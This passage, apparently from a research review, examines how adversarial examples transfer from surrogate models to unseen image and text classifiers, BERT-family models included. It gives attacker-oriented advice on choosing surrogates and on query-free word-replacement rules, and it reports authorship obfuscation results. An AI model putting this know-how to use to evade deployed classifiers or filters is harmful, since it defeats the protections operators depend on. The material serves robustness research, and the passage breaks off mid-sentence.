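The copies helped against three of the transformers, but much less than different networks did. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of diversity. But models derived from one another can do better. The best method in the same comparison fine-tuned a surrogate and sampled many versions of it, and its images fooled the four transformers 53.7% to 87.3% of the time.

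Attackers often choose similar surrogates by accident. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026), which is about fooling object detectors, criticises choosing surrogates at random or by intuition. Its method measures how similarly two models respond to small changes in an image, starts with the least similar pair, and keeps adding models unlike those already chosen.

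An attacker working with text could instead compare which candidates fool each surrogate. In the worked example, a candidate that fools one surrogate has a 36% chance of fooling any given other. Two surrogates that are fooled by nearly all the same candidates provide little more information than one. Being different from the others isn't enough reason to choose a surrogate, though, because a model that shares no weaknesses with the target only adds noise.

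Elaborate ways of weighting the surrogates seem to help little when the attacker knows nothing about the target. Wang and colleagues write in their review that equal weights work less well than weights that adapt during the attack, but their figures hardly support this. Simple averaging succeeded 66.8% of the time across 13 models, while four more elaborate methods scored 67.1%, 66.2%, 65.3% and 59.7%. These averages include the four surrogates, which the attacks almost always fool. The review also reports that papers often compare new attacks with weak rivals, and that several newer methods did no better than older ones under equal conditions, which is a reason to doubt reported gains from ensembles too.

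An attack can also avoid one model's quirks without using more surrogates. One attack in Wang and colleagues' tests used only ResNet-50 but applied many random changes while generating each image, and it fooled the same four transformers more than 90% of the time. Miller and Vosoughi (2020), in *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, got better transfer by stopping a surrogate's training early. On small images, a target's accuracy after the attack was 5.62% with an early version of the surrogate and 26.64% with the fully trained one. The gains were smaller on larger images, and one surrogate gave mixed results. They suggest that a less trained model has a simpler boundary, with fewer places where the attack can get stuck. My guess is that a text classifier might likewise learn broad associations before it memorises accidental patterns.

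### Targets unlike the surrogates

Fooling every surrogate doesn't guarantee success on an unseen model, as Cai, Song and colleagues (2022) note in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*. They generated images against 20 surrogates. When they weighted the surrogates equally, the images made the target model, VGG-19, give a chosen wrong label 54% of the time.

They then used VGG-19's outputs to adjust the weights. At each step they made two images, one with a surrogate's weight slightly higher and one with it slightly lower, submitted both to VGG-19, and kept the weight that came closer to success. The success rate reached 96% within 50 queries. Some of that gain comes from having more tries, but the weights that suit a particular target are evidently not equal. This method requires querying the target, so an attacker without access to it can't find those weights this way.

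In another test, Cai and colleagues prepared a sequence of images using VGG-19 as a practice target, then submitted them to other models until one image worked. Nearly all attacks succeeded except those on ViT-L-16, a vision transformer. Its success rate rose from 18% on the first image to 63% by the end of the sequence. ViT-L-16's outputs had no effect on the images, so the whole increase came from extra tries. Nineteen of the 20 surrogates were convolutional networks, and the other was a transformer. A majority filter would need ten votes, so the convolutional networks could pass a candidate without the transformer's vote.

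Whether an attack transfers depends on how the models were trained as well as on their architecture. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) compared two networks with the same architecture, one trained on labelled pictures and the other by contrastive learning, which teaches a network to match different versions of the same picture without labels. Adversarial images hardly transferred between them. By analogy, surrogates trained on labelled reviews may be poor stand-ins for a language model that classifies reviews by following instructions.

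Two easily fooled models also don't necessarily share a weakness. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) derives conditions on the data under which adversarial examples transfer, for changes that move an input from the average of one class towards the average of the other. It also constructs a task on which adversarial examples do not transfer between a linear model and a quadratic one. If the target in the worked example lacked the shared weakness, each candidate would have a 10% chance of fooling it, regardless of how many surrogates the candidate fooled.

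### What the theory proves

Some of this reasoning doesn't depend on assumptions about images. If the surrogates and the target are independent draws from the same population of models, the share of surrogates that a given candidate fools is an unbiased estimate of its chance of fooling the target. With three surrogates, the standard error of this estimate can be as high as 0.29, and it would take 100 surrogates to guarantee a standard error of at most 0.05. Choosing the candidates that fool the most surrogates also makes their estimates too high. In the worked example, candidates that fool all three surrogates fool the target only 68% of the time.

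Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, start from a similar population of models and describe their work as the first theoretical analysis of ensemble attacks. Loss measures how wrong a model's output is. The attacker finds the input with the highest average loss on N surrogates, but wants the one with the highest average loss over the whole population. The transferability error is the difference between these two inputs' average losses over the population.

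Yao and colleagues prove that this error is at most twice the largest gap, over all inputs, between the surrogate average and the population average. They then derive an upper limit on the error. For the simple networks they analyse, the limit shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so four times as many surrogates would halve it if nothing else changed. The limit grows as the surrogates become more dependent on one another, and exact copies generally violate a condition of the theorem. This agrees with the worked example, but the limit does not predict the success rate.

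The theorem assumes continuous inputs, where the attacker may choose any point within a small distance of the original. Sentences don't allow this. The step involving the two averages would still hold for a finite list of sentences if the attacker sent the one with the highest average loss, but it doesn't cover a majority filter, which sends every sentence that passes a threshold. Yao and colleagues also summarise earlier results that link transfer to smooth models, similar gradients or flat regions of the loss. These results describe how a model responds to tiny changes to the input, and don't carry over to word replacements.

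Another of their results seems to recommend disagreement. For squared error,

average loss over all models = loss of the average prediction + variance of the predictions.

They call the first term on the right vulnerability and the second diversity, and conclude that an attacker should want both to be high. Suppose the correct output is +1 and any negative output gives the wrong label. If two models both output −1, each has a squared error of 4 and both are fooled. If they output −3 and +1, the average squared error doubles to 8, half of which comes from the variance, but only one model is fooled. The diversity term therefore doesn't justify voting, because squared error depends on how wrong each model is, while a vote depends only on whether it is wrong.

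Wang and colleagues review another theoretical result that is closer to the reasoning behind the filter. In this result, transfer depends on how well the attack works on the surrogates and on the largest discrepancy between them. The resulting method, M3D, creates images that two surrogates get wrong in the same way. Like the attacks that Yao and colleagues study, it builds in this agreement from the start instead of selecting images afterwards.

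Yao and colleagues tested their theory with 54 small image networks and a larger convolutional network as the target. Attacks succeeded more often as they added surrogates, up to 18 in a single attack. The variance was about ten times smaller than the loss in one set of tests and about a hundred times smaller in another, so diversity, as they define it, contributed little. They added simple feed-forward networks first and convolutional ones later, so the later surrogates were more like the target. This could explain part of the improvement they attribute to the number of surrogates.

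## Transfer measured across 63 classifiers

Results on images can only suggest how well altered sentences will transfer. For text, the broadest controlled study seems to be that of Yuan and colleagues (final version 2021), who trained 63 classifiers, attacked them, and tested the successful sentences on the other models. Its newest models are BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, so its figures may not hold for the large language models that people now use as classifiers. It also doesn't test choosing sentences by how many surrogates they fool. But it measures how often a sentence that fools one classifier also fools another, and which differences between classifiers affect this most, both of which an attacker needs to know when choosing surrogates.

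### The models and the attacks

Sixty of the 63 models combine one of ten networks with one of six kinds of input. The networks are LSTMs and bidirectional LSTMs with one, two or four layers, and CNNs with one, two, four or six. Four of the inputs are whole words and differ only in their initial embeddings, the numbers that represent each word when training starts. These are random or come from GloVe, word2vec or fastText, three collections of embeddings already learned from large amounts of text. The fifth input is single characters. The sixth combines words and characters and uses ELMo, a pre-trained network that represents each word according to the sentence around it. The remaining three models are BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, which take sub-words as input, with common words kept whole and rarer ones split into pieces.

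Yuan and colleagues attacked these models with PWWS and with a genetic attack, which keeps a population of altered versions of a text and recombines the most promising ones. Both attacks replaced words with WordNet synonyms of the same part of speech. The genetic attack normally uses a language model to filter out words that don't fit the context, but this would have removed 65% of the possible replacements on average. They switched the filter off to treat both attacks alike, so some of the altered sentences probably read badly.

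They attacked 1,000 randomly selected test texts from each dataset, MR and AG News. They picked 500 sentences that had fooled the source model and measured their transfer rate to each of the other models. With 500 sentences, a single rate near 35% has a standard error of about two percentage points, but the published figures are averages over many pairs of models and should be steadier.

### Tokenization matters most

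To find out which differences between models reduce transfer, Yuan and colleagues changed one feature of the source model at a time. For example, to measure the effect of architecture on transfer to a two-layer LSTM with random word embeddings, they attacked a two-layer bidirectional LSTM and a two-layer CNN that also used random word embeddings, then tested the resulting adversarial sentences on the first LSTM.

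Raw transfer rates can mislead because some models are easier to fool than others, whichever model the sentences were written to fool. Yuan and colleagues therefore measured a base rate for each target. They trained two copies of the target from different random starting points, attacked one copy, and tested the resulting sentences on the other. The meaningful measure is how far the transfer rate from a different source falls below this base rate.

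They explain why the base rate is subtracted with a hypothetical case. Sentences written against model C fool model A 70% of the time and model B 50% of the time, while the base rates are 90% for A and 60% for B. C is closer to B, because its sentences fall 10 points below B's base rate and 20 points below A's, even though they fool A more often. The subtraction should also cancel most of the effect of a target's mistakes on unaltered texts, since these mistakes raise both rates.

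The table gives the average shortfall in percentage points when the source differs from the target in one respect.

| What differs | AG News, PWWS | MR, PWWS | AG News, genetic attack | MR, genetic attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenization (how the model divides text into units) | 28.6 | 28.5 | 3.0 | 4.9 |
| Architecture | 19.7 | 14.5 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Embedding | 8.5 | 11.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Capacity (number of layers) | 6.6 | 4.5 | 1.3 | 1.1 |

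The order is the same in all four columns, but I put much more weight on the PWWS results because the genetic attack's differences are tiny. Embedding and capacity, for example, are only 0.2 points apart on AG News. A small shortfall could also mean either that the sentences transfer almost equally well to every model, or that they transfer so poorly, even to a second copy of the source, that the transfer rate has little room to fall.

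It makes sense that tokenization affects transfer. A model that reads whole words treats "funny" and "laughable" as separate vocabulary entries, and may have learned something odd about one of them. A model that reads characters has no such entries, so it may not share the error. Liu and colleagues also name differences in tokenization as an obstacle to transfer between text models.

The experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of tokenization. The models that combine words and characters all use ELMo, so they also differ from the rest in pre-training. The only models that use sub-words are those in the BERT family, which are also the only transformers. The comparison between words and characters is the least confounded, but few attackers will need it because most classifiers they can download today use sub-words.

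### Transfer to and from BERT

The next table gives transfer rates on AG News under PWWS, without any subtraction. Each rate is averaged over all pairs of models of the two kinds. "BERT" covers BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT.

| Source | Target: BERT | Target: CNN | Target: bidirectional LSTM | Target: LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.396 | 0.348 | 0.346 | 0.357 |
| CNN | 0.169 | 0.442 | 0.334 | 0.343 |
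| Bidirectional LSTM | 0.183 | 0.337 | 0.420 | 0.387 |
| LSTM | 0.190 | 0.353 | 0.394 | 0.448 |

Sentences written against a BERT model fool an LSTM 35.7% of the time, while those written against an LSTM fool a BERT model 19.0% of the time. Jin and colleagues also found that attacks on full-length film reviews transferred better from BERT to a CNN than from the CNN to BERT.

Yuan and colleagues found that the BERT models spread their attention over more of a text's words, while the other models often concentrate on a few keywords. If an LSTM relies on one keyword, replacing that word may be enough to fool it, but a BERT model can still use the rest of the sentence. An attack on BERT therefore has to weaken more of the evidence, including some that the LSTM also uses. Yuan and colleagues also mention pre-training and tokenization as possible reasons for the difference in transfer, and the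 experiment can't separate these from attention.

This asymmetry doesn't always appear. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* tested transfer in both directions between an LSTM and BERT, using phrases inserted into single-sentence film reviews. Phrases found with the LSTM lowered BERT's accuracy by 13.9 points on positive reviews and 51.2 on negative ones. Phrases found with BERT lowered the LSTM's accuracy by 41.3 points on positive reviews and 25.3 on negative ones. Each direction was stronger for one label, but the average drops were almost equal, at 32.6 points from LSTM to BERT and 33.3 from BERT to LSTM.

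BERT is the best single source in the table for an attacker who changes words and thinks each of the four kinds of target equally likely. Its average rate is 0.362, compared with 0.346 for the LSTM and 0.322 for the CNN. Yuan and colleagues say of the same results that sentences made with BERT models transfer slightly worse than others, but this is only partly true. Against an LSTM, they do worse than sentences made with a bidirectional LSTM but better than sentences made with a CNN.

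### Which inputs go together

Grouping the models by input instead of architecture gives the following rates, again on AG News with PWWS. The first four rows and columns are word-based models.

| Source | Random | GloVe | word2vec | fastText | Character | ELMo | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.457 | 0.389 | 0.445 | 0.434 | 0.214 | 0.315 | 0.166 |
| GloVe | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.489 | 0.493 | 0.219 | 0.336 | 0.174 |
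| word2vec | 0.473 | 0.413 | 0.472 | 0.461 | 0.216 | 0.316 | 0.165 |
| fastText | 0.481 | 0.442 | 0.482 | 0.488 | 0.222 | 0.330 | 0.169 |
| Character | 0.261 | 0.233 | 0.256 | 0.256 | 0.386 | 0.300 | 0.186 |
| ELMo | 0.406 | 0.379 | 0.401 | 0.405 | 0.256 | 0.679 | 0.216 |
| BERT | 0.348 | 0.329 | 0.343 | 0.348 | 0.328 | 0.408 | 0.396 |

The transfer rates in the table average 0.354. This is close to the rate in the invented example used earlier to explain voting, where a sentence that fooled one model had a 36% chance of fooling another. But the example used the same rate for every pair of models, while the measured rates range from 0.165 to 0.679.

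Adversarial sentences made to fool one word-based model also fool another between 38.9% and 50.3% of the time, whichever embeddings the models use, but they fool a character model only about 22% of the time. Three word-based models would therefore make a poor set of surrogates, because fooling all three would mostly show that a sentence fools word-based models.

The transfer rate is highest between two ELMo models. These models share a large pre-trained component, whereas models with GloVe share only their initial word embeddings, which raises the rate much less. I suspect that every classifier built on the shared component inherits its weaknesses. If so, knowing which pre-trained model the target was built on would help an attacker a lot.

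Yuan and colleagues conclude that pre-training makes a model harder to fool by transfer. The BERT results support this, but the word-embedding results give it little support. Transfer to BERT averages 0.210, compared with 0.415 for targets with random embeddings, 0.413 for word2vec and 0.412 for fastText. Only GloVe, at 0.384, is noticeably lower than random embeddings. Within the BERT family, models pre-trained on more data were harder to fool with sentences made using models pre-trained on less, and sentences made using the models with more pre-training data transferred slightly better.

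They recommend that anyone assembling surrogates include at least one model for each kind of tokenization and not bother with many different depths. The surrogates that Chiramal and Soh used for the majority filter were all transformers that read sub-words, so by this standard those models vary less than the number of different names suggests.

### Choosing a small set of surrogates

Yuan and colleagues next looked for a small set of surrogates that would work against the whole pool. They score a set S with a fitness function:

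f(S) = (1/|T|) × Σ_{t∈T} max_{s∈S, s≠t} min_{a∈A} r(s, t, a)

Here T is the pool of models, |T| is its size, A is the set of attacks, and r(s, t, a) is the transfer rate from surrogate s to target t under attack a. For each pair of models, the formula uses the transfer rate of the attack that transfers worse. For each target, it then takes the highest of these rates among the surrogates in the set, excluding the target itself. The fitness is the average of these highest rates over all targets.

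A genetic algorithm searches for the set with the highest fitness. It starts with random sets of a fixed size, selects two based on their fitness, merges them, and draws a new set of the original size from the result. Sometimes it also replaces one member with another model from the pool. It repeats this for a fixed number of generations. There are about 68 million ways to choose six models from 63, and the algorithm needs to score only a fraction of them.

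For comparison, a senior researcher also chose sets by hand, using a simple strategy that started with the model whose sentences transferred best. A small version of the problem shows how such a strategy can work. It uses only the PWWS rates for the seven kinds of input in the table above and assumes the attacker will face one new model of each kind.

| Surrogates | Average of the best rates |
|---|---|
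| ELMo | 0.392 |
| ELMo, GloVe | 0.445 |
| ELMo, GloVe, BERT | 0.481 |
| ELMo, GloVe, BERT, Character | 0.490 |
| All seven | 0.490 |

At each step, the table adds the surrogate that raises the average most, and no other set of the same size has a higher average. Adding more than four surrogates doesn't raise the average further, because GloVe already matches or beats the other word-based models against every word-based target. GloVe and fastText together would average 0.385, the same as GloVe alone. In the full pool of 63, where models also differ in architecture and depth, Yuan and colleagues found that the gains shrank beyond six surrogates.

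This fitness function doesn't suit a majority filter very well. It rewards a set that contains one good stand-in for each target, but a majority filter works best when most of the set predicts the target. If the surrogates are ELMo, GloVe and BERT and the target is a BERT model, only the BERT surrogate is much use, with a transfer rate of 0.396 against 0.216 for ELMo and 0.174 for GloVe. Yet a sentence can pass the two-of-three filter by fooling ELMo and GloVe without fooling the BERT surrogate. Counting votes equally may therefore be a poor choice when the surrogates were picked for coverage.

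Yuan and colleagues averaged the surrogates' logits, the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities, and wrote sentences to fool the average rather than counting how many surrogates each sentence fooled. These sentences transferred much better than those made with a single model, and on some targets better than those made with a second copy of the target itself. The fitness function only approximates this combined-score attack, because it uses the rates of single surrogates and includes no results from sentences written against their average.

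The other models in the pool also aren't strictly held-out targets, because the search has already used the measured transfer rates to them. Yuan and colleagues leave the chosen surrogates out of the test when they compare sets, which removes only the obvious overlap. An attacker who can't query the target doesn't have its transfer rates and can only hope that the pool contains a similar model. With 63 models, the rates for any one of them probably have little influence on the choice, so I expect this inflates the results only slightly.

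### Replacement rules from the surrogates

An attack on the averaged scores must be run again for every new text. Yuan and colleagues also derived a list of word replacements that an attacker can apply to any text without running a model on it. Their method, HAWR, tries replacements in many texts and records how much each one changes the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the combined surrogates assign to a label. Replacements that consistently mislead the surrogates become rules.

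Three news items altered by these rules fooled all 63 models. In one, about a Senate committee reversing a decision to cut NASA's budget, "cut" became "contract". In another, "President Bush" became "Chairman Bush" and "keep tax cuts" became "preserve tax cuts". In the third, "Nortel Networks Corp." became "Nortel Web Corp." and "senior executives" became "senior administrators". "Chairman" is common in business news, so it could plausibly lead a classifier to assign a political story to the wrong topic. The rules are also clumsy, since they changed Nortel's name. Liu and colleagues, who later reran HAWR to compare it with their own method, criticise it for ignoring differences in meaning between texts.

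On AG News, the rules succeeded 69.0% of the time on average without querying the target, while PWWS reached 69.1% with about 176 queries per text. This is the study's most impressive result, but the average overstates the rules' effectiveness in two ways.

The average success rate covers all 63 models, and Yuan and colleagues don't say that they left out the six surrogates from which they derived the rules. Including those six can't have raised the average much, because even if the rules had fooled them every time, the average for the other 57 would still be 65.7%. The average also mostly reflects LSTMs and CNNs, which make up 60 of the 63 models. The other three are transformers. Against BERT, which Yuan and colleagues report as a representative model, the rules succeeded 33.0% of the time. An attacker today is far more likely to face something like BERT than a one-layer LSTM, so 33.0%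 is a better guide than the average.

The comparison also allowed an attack to change up to 30% of the words, which is 12 words in an average AG News item and six in an average MR sentence. Changing six words substantially alters such a short sentence, although an attack may change fewer.

### Rules from word counts

Some of this success doesn't require surrogates at all. Yuan and colleagues compared HAWR with rules based on pointwise mutual information, or PMI, which measures how strongly a word goes with a label in the training data:

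PMI(word, label) = log [p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label))]

The PMI is zero if the word is equally common with and without the label, and positive if it is more common with the label. Suppose 50% of all reviews are positive, compared with 60% of those containing "funny" and 10% of those containing "laughable". The PMI with "positive" is then log(0.6/0.5), or about 0.18, for "funny", and log(0.1/0.5), or about −1.61, for "laughable". From these counts alone, one would expect replacing "funny" with "laughable" to push a classifier towards "negative".

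Rules derived in this way succeeded 39.6% of the time on AG News and 79.0% on MR. The surrogates therefore added 29.4 percentage points over counting alone on AG News. Counting alone worked very well on MR, where sentiment depends heavily on single words, the sentences are short, and there is only one wrong label to reach. Counting also favours synonyms that lean toward the opposite sentiment, such as "laughable", so some of the successes on MR may be sentences whose sentiment changed.

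These results support the idea that many models learn the same word-label associations from similar data. They also make word counting a baseline for methods that use several surrogates. An attacker with labelled film reviews can count words in minutes, so using several surrogates is worthwhile only if it works clearly better.

### Rules from a single model

The comparison with PMI shows what models add to counting, but not whether the attacker needs several of them. Rules from one model are more informative about that. *Query-Efficient Textual Adversarial Example Generation for Black-Box Attacks* (Yu, Chen and He, 2024) derives such rules in a method called ABPfree.

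They ran PWWS against one model on about 10,000 texts and recorded every replacement it made. For a word w and a synonym w′, the score of the replacement is

A(w, w′) = P(w, w′) × I(w, w′),

where P is the number of times PWWS replaced w with w′ divided by the number of times w occurred, and I is the average fall in the model's score for the correct label. If "mournful" occurs 40 times, PWWS replaces it with "pained" in ten of them, and the score falls by 0.3 on average, then P is 0.25 and A is 0.075. Yu and colleagues calculate these scores separately for each label. To alter a new text, ABPfree ranks its words by their best available replacement and changes the top 25%.

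One example is the positive review "Oliveira seems to pursue silent film representation with every mournful composition." ABPfree changed "seems" to "ostensibly" and "mournful" to "pained", which left the sentence without a main verb, and BERT labelled it negative. Ten volunteers judged ABPfree's sentences "natural" 70.8% of the time, compared with 86.5% for unaltered reviews. They weren't asked whether the reviews were still positive or negative.

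ABPfree fooled BERT on 68.3% of MR sentences when its rules came from that same BERT model. This is "query-free" only in a narrow sense, because PWWS needs about 400 queries per MR sentence, and collecting the statistics for the rules from the target would take nearly four million. An attacker without access to the target has to collect them from a surrogate, so the transfer figures are the relevant ones.

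| Rules or sentences made with | Target | PWWS | ABPfree |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | ALBERT | 40.6% | 57.5% |
| BERT | LSTM | 39.7% | 49.7% |
| ALBERT | BERT | 33.5% | 48.2% |
| ALBERT | LSTM | 38.0% | 51.5% |
| LSTM | BERT | 22.8% | 44.7% |
| LSTM | ALBERT | 33.2% | 56.3% |

One surrogate and one try per sentence are enough to fool a different model about half the time. ABPfree beats ordinary transfer from PWWS in every row, with the widest margins when the source model is an LSTM.

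Part of the advantage is that ABPfree changes more words. PWWS stops once it has fooled the surrogate, which on MR takes about 11% of the words, so the surrogate may only barely misclassify the final text. ABPfree changes a quarter of the words even if fewer would fool the surrogate. Averaging over thousands of texts may also help, because it gives little weight to a replacement that worked once because of a quirk of one sentence. A fair test would let PWWS continue until it had changed as many words as ABPfree.

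An attack's success on its source model is weak evidence that it will transfer. In the same comparison, inserted triggers found with ALBERT fooled ALBERT on 99.2% of MR sentences but BERT on only 0.8%.

ABPfree also works when the surrogates are trained on somewhat different data. Rules collected on MR fooled a BERT model on 87.2% of IMDB reviews, though rules collected on IMDB worked on only 47.0% of MR sentences. The long IMDB reviews are easier to attack in this test because a quarter of an average review is more than 50 words.

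Yu and colleagues also pooled the statistics from BERT, ALBERT and an LSTM, which comes close to testing whether several surrogates are better than one. The pooled rules did worse in eight of nine tests. On MR, the success rate fell from 68.3% to 64.7% against BERT, from 78.6% to 73.6% against ALBERT, and from 84.6% to 69.0% against the LSTM. Yu and colleagues suggest that pooling makes it harder to identify the most critical words.

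But this comparison doesn't show whether pooling helps an attacker who has no access to the target. Each pool included the target's own statistics, and Yu and colleagues compared it with rules made from the target alone. Adding two other models unsurprisingly diluted the best possible information. The useful experiment would pool BERT and ALBERT, attack the LSTM, and compare the result with the 49.7% and 51.5% that each achieves alone.

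They nevertheless credit pooling with better transfer between models. In the transfer test of the query-free attack, they pooled statistics from three datasets for a single model. The average over the six pairs in the table above was 50.5% with pooling and 51.3% without it, so this kind of pooling did not improve transfer.

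## Experiments that attack the surrogates' combined output

With a majority filter, the attacker writes the candidate sentences first, then uses the votes of the full set of surrogates to decide which ones to send. A combined-score attack uses all the surrogates while writing each sentence. It adds up or averages their outputs after every trial change and keeps the change that most lowers the combined score for the correct label.

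The two rules can give different results for the same sentence. The table shows the probabilities that three surrogates might assign to the correct label for two invented candidates in a two-label task.

| Candidate | Surrogate 1 | Surrogate 2 | Surrogate 3 | Surrogates fooled | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 2 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1 | 0.37 |

The majority filter keeps A and rejects B. An attack on the average would choose B, because A's average is still above 0.5. It isn't obvious which candidate is more likely to fool a fourth model. A narrowly fools two surrogates and clearly fails to fool the third, while B's average is low because one surrogate is confidently wrong.

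The larger difference is in how well each method searches. If an attack has to replace five words in a review and each word has ten synonyms, there are 100,000 possible combinations. A combined-score attack that works through the words one at a time tests only 50 versions, because it can build on partial progress. It can keep a synonym that lowers the average score from 0.95 to 0.85 even if no surrogate has changed its label yet, whereas the vote count would stay the same. Chiramal and Soh's successful candidates each changed one word, and a filter limited to such candidates would reject all of them for this review. A high success rate for a combined-score attack is therefore weak evidence that the same surrogates could pick out good sentences from a finished batch.

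### Hiding an author's style

An attacker can also use the surrogates' majority vote to guide the writing of adversarial text. In *Avengers Ensemble! Improving Transferability of Authorship Obfuscation* (2021), Haroon, Zaffar and colleagues used such a vote to disguise who wrote a text. Classifiers can often identify an anonymous author from habits such as punctuation and the use of small words like "by" and "that". An author who wants to stay anonymous can rewrite the text to mislead such a classifier, but usually doesn't know which one an investigator will use.

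Mutant-X, an earlier program, rewrites the text by swapping words for others with similar meanings. It scores each new version and keeps the five best for the next round. A version scores well if an internal classifier assigns a low probability to the true author and the text stays close in meaning to the original. Mutant-X normally stops once it fools its internal classifier. Haroon and colleagues ran it for the full number of rounds instead, because stopping at the first success could leave a text that fools no other classifier. They then changed the internal classifier and kept the other settings the same.

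The experiments compared three internal classifiers. The first was a support vector machine (SVM), which in its linear form multiplies each feature of a text by a learned weight and adds the results. The second was a random forest, a large collection of decision trees that vote. The third, the proposed method, was an ensemble of ten linear SVMs that also vote. Each SVM in the ensemble used only 30 features, chosen at random from a standard set that covers letters, digits, punctuation, parts of speech and function words.

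Restricting each of the ten SVMs to 30 features forces them to rely on different writing habits. A classifier that sees every feature can rely mainly on a few. In one of its comparisons between authors, the single SVM's top five features were "by", "and", "was", "in" and "that". The random forest's top five had none of these, but included the letter "a", the digit 1 and the words "is" and "had". Rewriting guided by the single SVM may therefore leave many of the random forest's features unchanged. An SVM that never sees "by" or "and" has to rely on other features, so the rewriting has to disguise more of the author's style to fool most of the ten.

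This vote also differs from the majority filter in that enough classifiers have to name the same wrong author. Haroon and colleagues sorted the authors into groups of five, so a classifier can be wrong in four ways. Suppose four of the ten SVMs name the true author and the other six split 2, 2, 1 and 1 among the rest. Six of the ten are wrong, which would satisfy the majority filter, but the true author still has the most votes.

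The test passages were about 500 words long and came from a collection by 45 authors. The table shows how often each of eleven targets attributed the rewritten passages to the wrong author. The last four targets used different features than the internal classifiers did.

| Target | Guided by one SVM | Guided by a random forest | Guided by ten SVMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 93.7% | 26.2% | 61.0% |
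| Random forest | 1.6% | 28.2% | 18.4% |
| Ensemble of ten SVMs | 7.4% | 29.1% | 71.9% |
| Nearest neighbours | 18.5% | 19.4% | 41.6% |
| Naive Bayes | 20.6% | 18.4% | 52.9% |
| Neural network | 10.1% | 14.6% | 21.9% |
| Logistic regression | 1.6% | 5.8% | 15.8% |
| SVM, other features | 5.0% | 24.0% | 32.0% |
| Linear discriminant analysis, other features | 15.0% | 28.0% | 39.0% |
| Naive Bayes, other features | 10.5% | 20.0% | 32.0% |
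| Neural network, other features | 16.9% | 25.2% | 31.0% |
| Average of all eleven | 18.3% | 21.7% | 38.0% |
| Average without the first and third targets (recalculated) | 11.1% | 20.4% | 31.6% |

The published average of 38.0% includes two targets that are similar to the ensemble. One is the ensemble itself, retrained with new random features, and the other is an SVM, the kind of classifier from which the ensemble is built. The SVM target is also the model that guided the rewriting in the first column, which explains the 93.7%. Without these two targets, the ensemble still has a clear lead, averaging 31.6% against 20.4% for the random forest and 11.1% for the single SVM. The lead remains clear if the random-forest target is also excluded, because it favours rewriting guided by a random forest, and the averages are then 33.3%, 19.4% and 12.3%.

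Even so, most of the disguises failed. After ensemble-guided rewriting, the targets still identified the right author 62% of the time on average, compared with 20% for random guessing among five authors. The attack's success rates also include any passages that the target would have got wrong without the rewriting.

Voting alone can't explain the ensemble's lead, because a random forest also votes and texts rewritten to fool it transferred much less well. Exactly how the features are divided among the SVMs doesn't seem to matter much. When Haroon and colleagues gave each SVM one natural family of features, such as punctuation or letter pairs, the average over all targets was 37.1%. When they ranked the features by how strongly they depended on the author and dealt them out in that order, it was 34.7%. They still prefer random subsets, partly because an investigator could more easily predict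 the natural families and train a classifier to recognise the disguised texts.

The ensemble-guided attack transferred better, but it also changed the texts more. METEOR, a similarity score between 0 and 1, averaged 0.36 for texts guided by the ensemble, 0.42 for the random forest and 0.40 for the single SVM. Haroon and colleagues accept that fooling a wider range of classifiers requires larger changes. But larger changes could also help an attack guided by a single classifier, and their experiment doesn't separate the effect of the ensemble from that of the larger changes. A fairer comparison would let the random-forest version keep changing its texts until their average score also fell to 0.36.

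### Why disagreement made transfer worse

Haroon and colleagues found that Mutant-X's success rate fell as the surrogates in the ensemble disagreed more. They ran it with ten ensembles at each of four levels of disagreement, measured by an entropy score that is near 0 when the members mostly give the same answers and near 1 when they mostly differ. Attacks built with more diverse ensembles should have transferred better, because the case for using several surrogates depends on their having different quirks.

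They attribute this to how Mutant-X uses the ensemble's confidence. When the members disagree, the ensemble's confidence is low even if its answer is right. Suppose it names the true author of the original passage with only four votes out of ten. If the score is the share of votes, Mutant-X starts from a probability of 0.4 and may treat the author as fairly well hidden before changing a word. Since it also penalises changes in meaning, it may rewrite less than it would if it started from 0.9. Haroon and colleagues caution that the problem is probably specific to Mutant-X, and that attacks that don't rely on confidence in this way could behave differently.

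Another reason not to take the result as advice to choose similar surrogates is that selecting for disagreement also tends to select inaccurate classifiers, since two that name different authors for the same passage can't both be right. For transfer, it is more useful to have surrogates that all label the original correctly but respond to different changes. The entropy score instead measures disagreement about labels. Inaccurate surrogates would also make a majority filter less reliable, because a surrogate that mislabels the original text will usually count as fooled by whatever the attacker sends it.

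### TextFooler against several models at once

*Ensemble transfer attack targeting text classification systems* (Kwon and Lee, 2022) applied the idea to synonym substitution. It extended TextFooler, which replaces the most important words one by one, to produce a single sentence that fools several models at once. On film reviews, this attack succeeded 71.64% of the time. Sentences produced by running TextFooler against one model succeeded 19.01% of the time when that model was a CNN, 24.29% for an LSTM and 44.96% for BERT.

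Kwon and Lee's method seems to do more than pool the three single-model attacks. If an attacker sent three sentences, one made with each model, and their successes were independent, at least one would work for about 66% of reviews. The real figure would probably be lower, because some reviews are easier to attack whichever model the attacker uses. Kwon and Lee's method does better than 66% with one combined sentence.

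The combined sentence may also contain more changes. TextFooler stops once it has fooled its model, so a version that attacks several models must continue until it has fooled the most resistant one. If the CNN changes its answer after two replacements and BERT after six, the combined attack makes at least six. Part of the improvement over attacking the CNN alone could then come from the extra replacements. The same problem affected the comparison between ABPfree and PWWS, where the more successful method also changed more words. To isolate the value of using several surrogates, an attacker could keep attacking BERT alone until the sentence contained as many replacements as the combined one.

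Requiring a sentence to fool every surrogate is also more like a unanimous vote than a majority vote. In the earlier invented voting example, the filter that kept only sentences that fooled all three surrogates was the most accurate, but it rejected 96.5% of candidates. A combined-score attack avoids many of these rejections because it can keep revising a sentence until all the surrogates are wrong.

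### How SEP-Attack writes its candidates

Liu and colleagues designed SEP-Attack to correct two faults they see in earlier methods of this kind: treating all surrogates as equally useful and relying on poor estimates of which words matter.

The attack measures its progress with a weighted margin:

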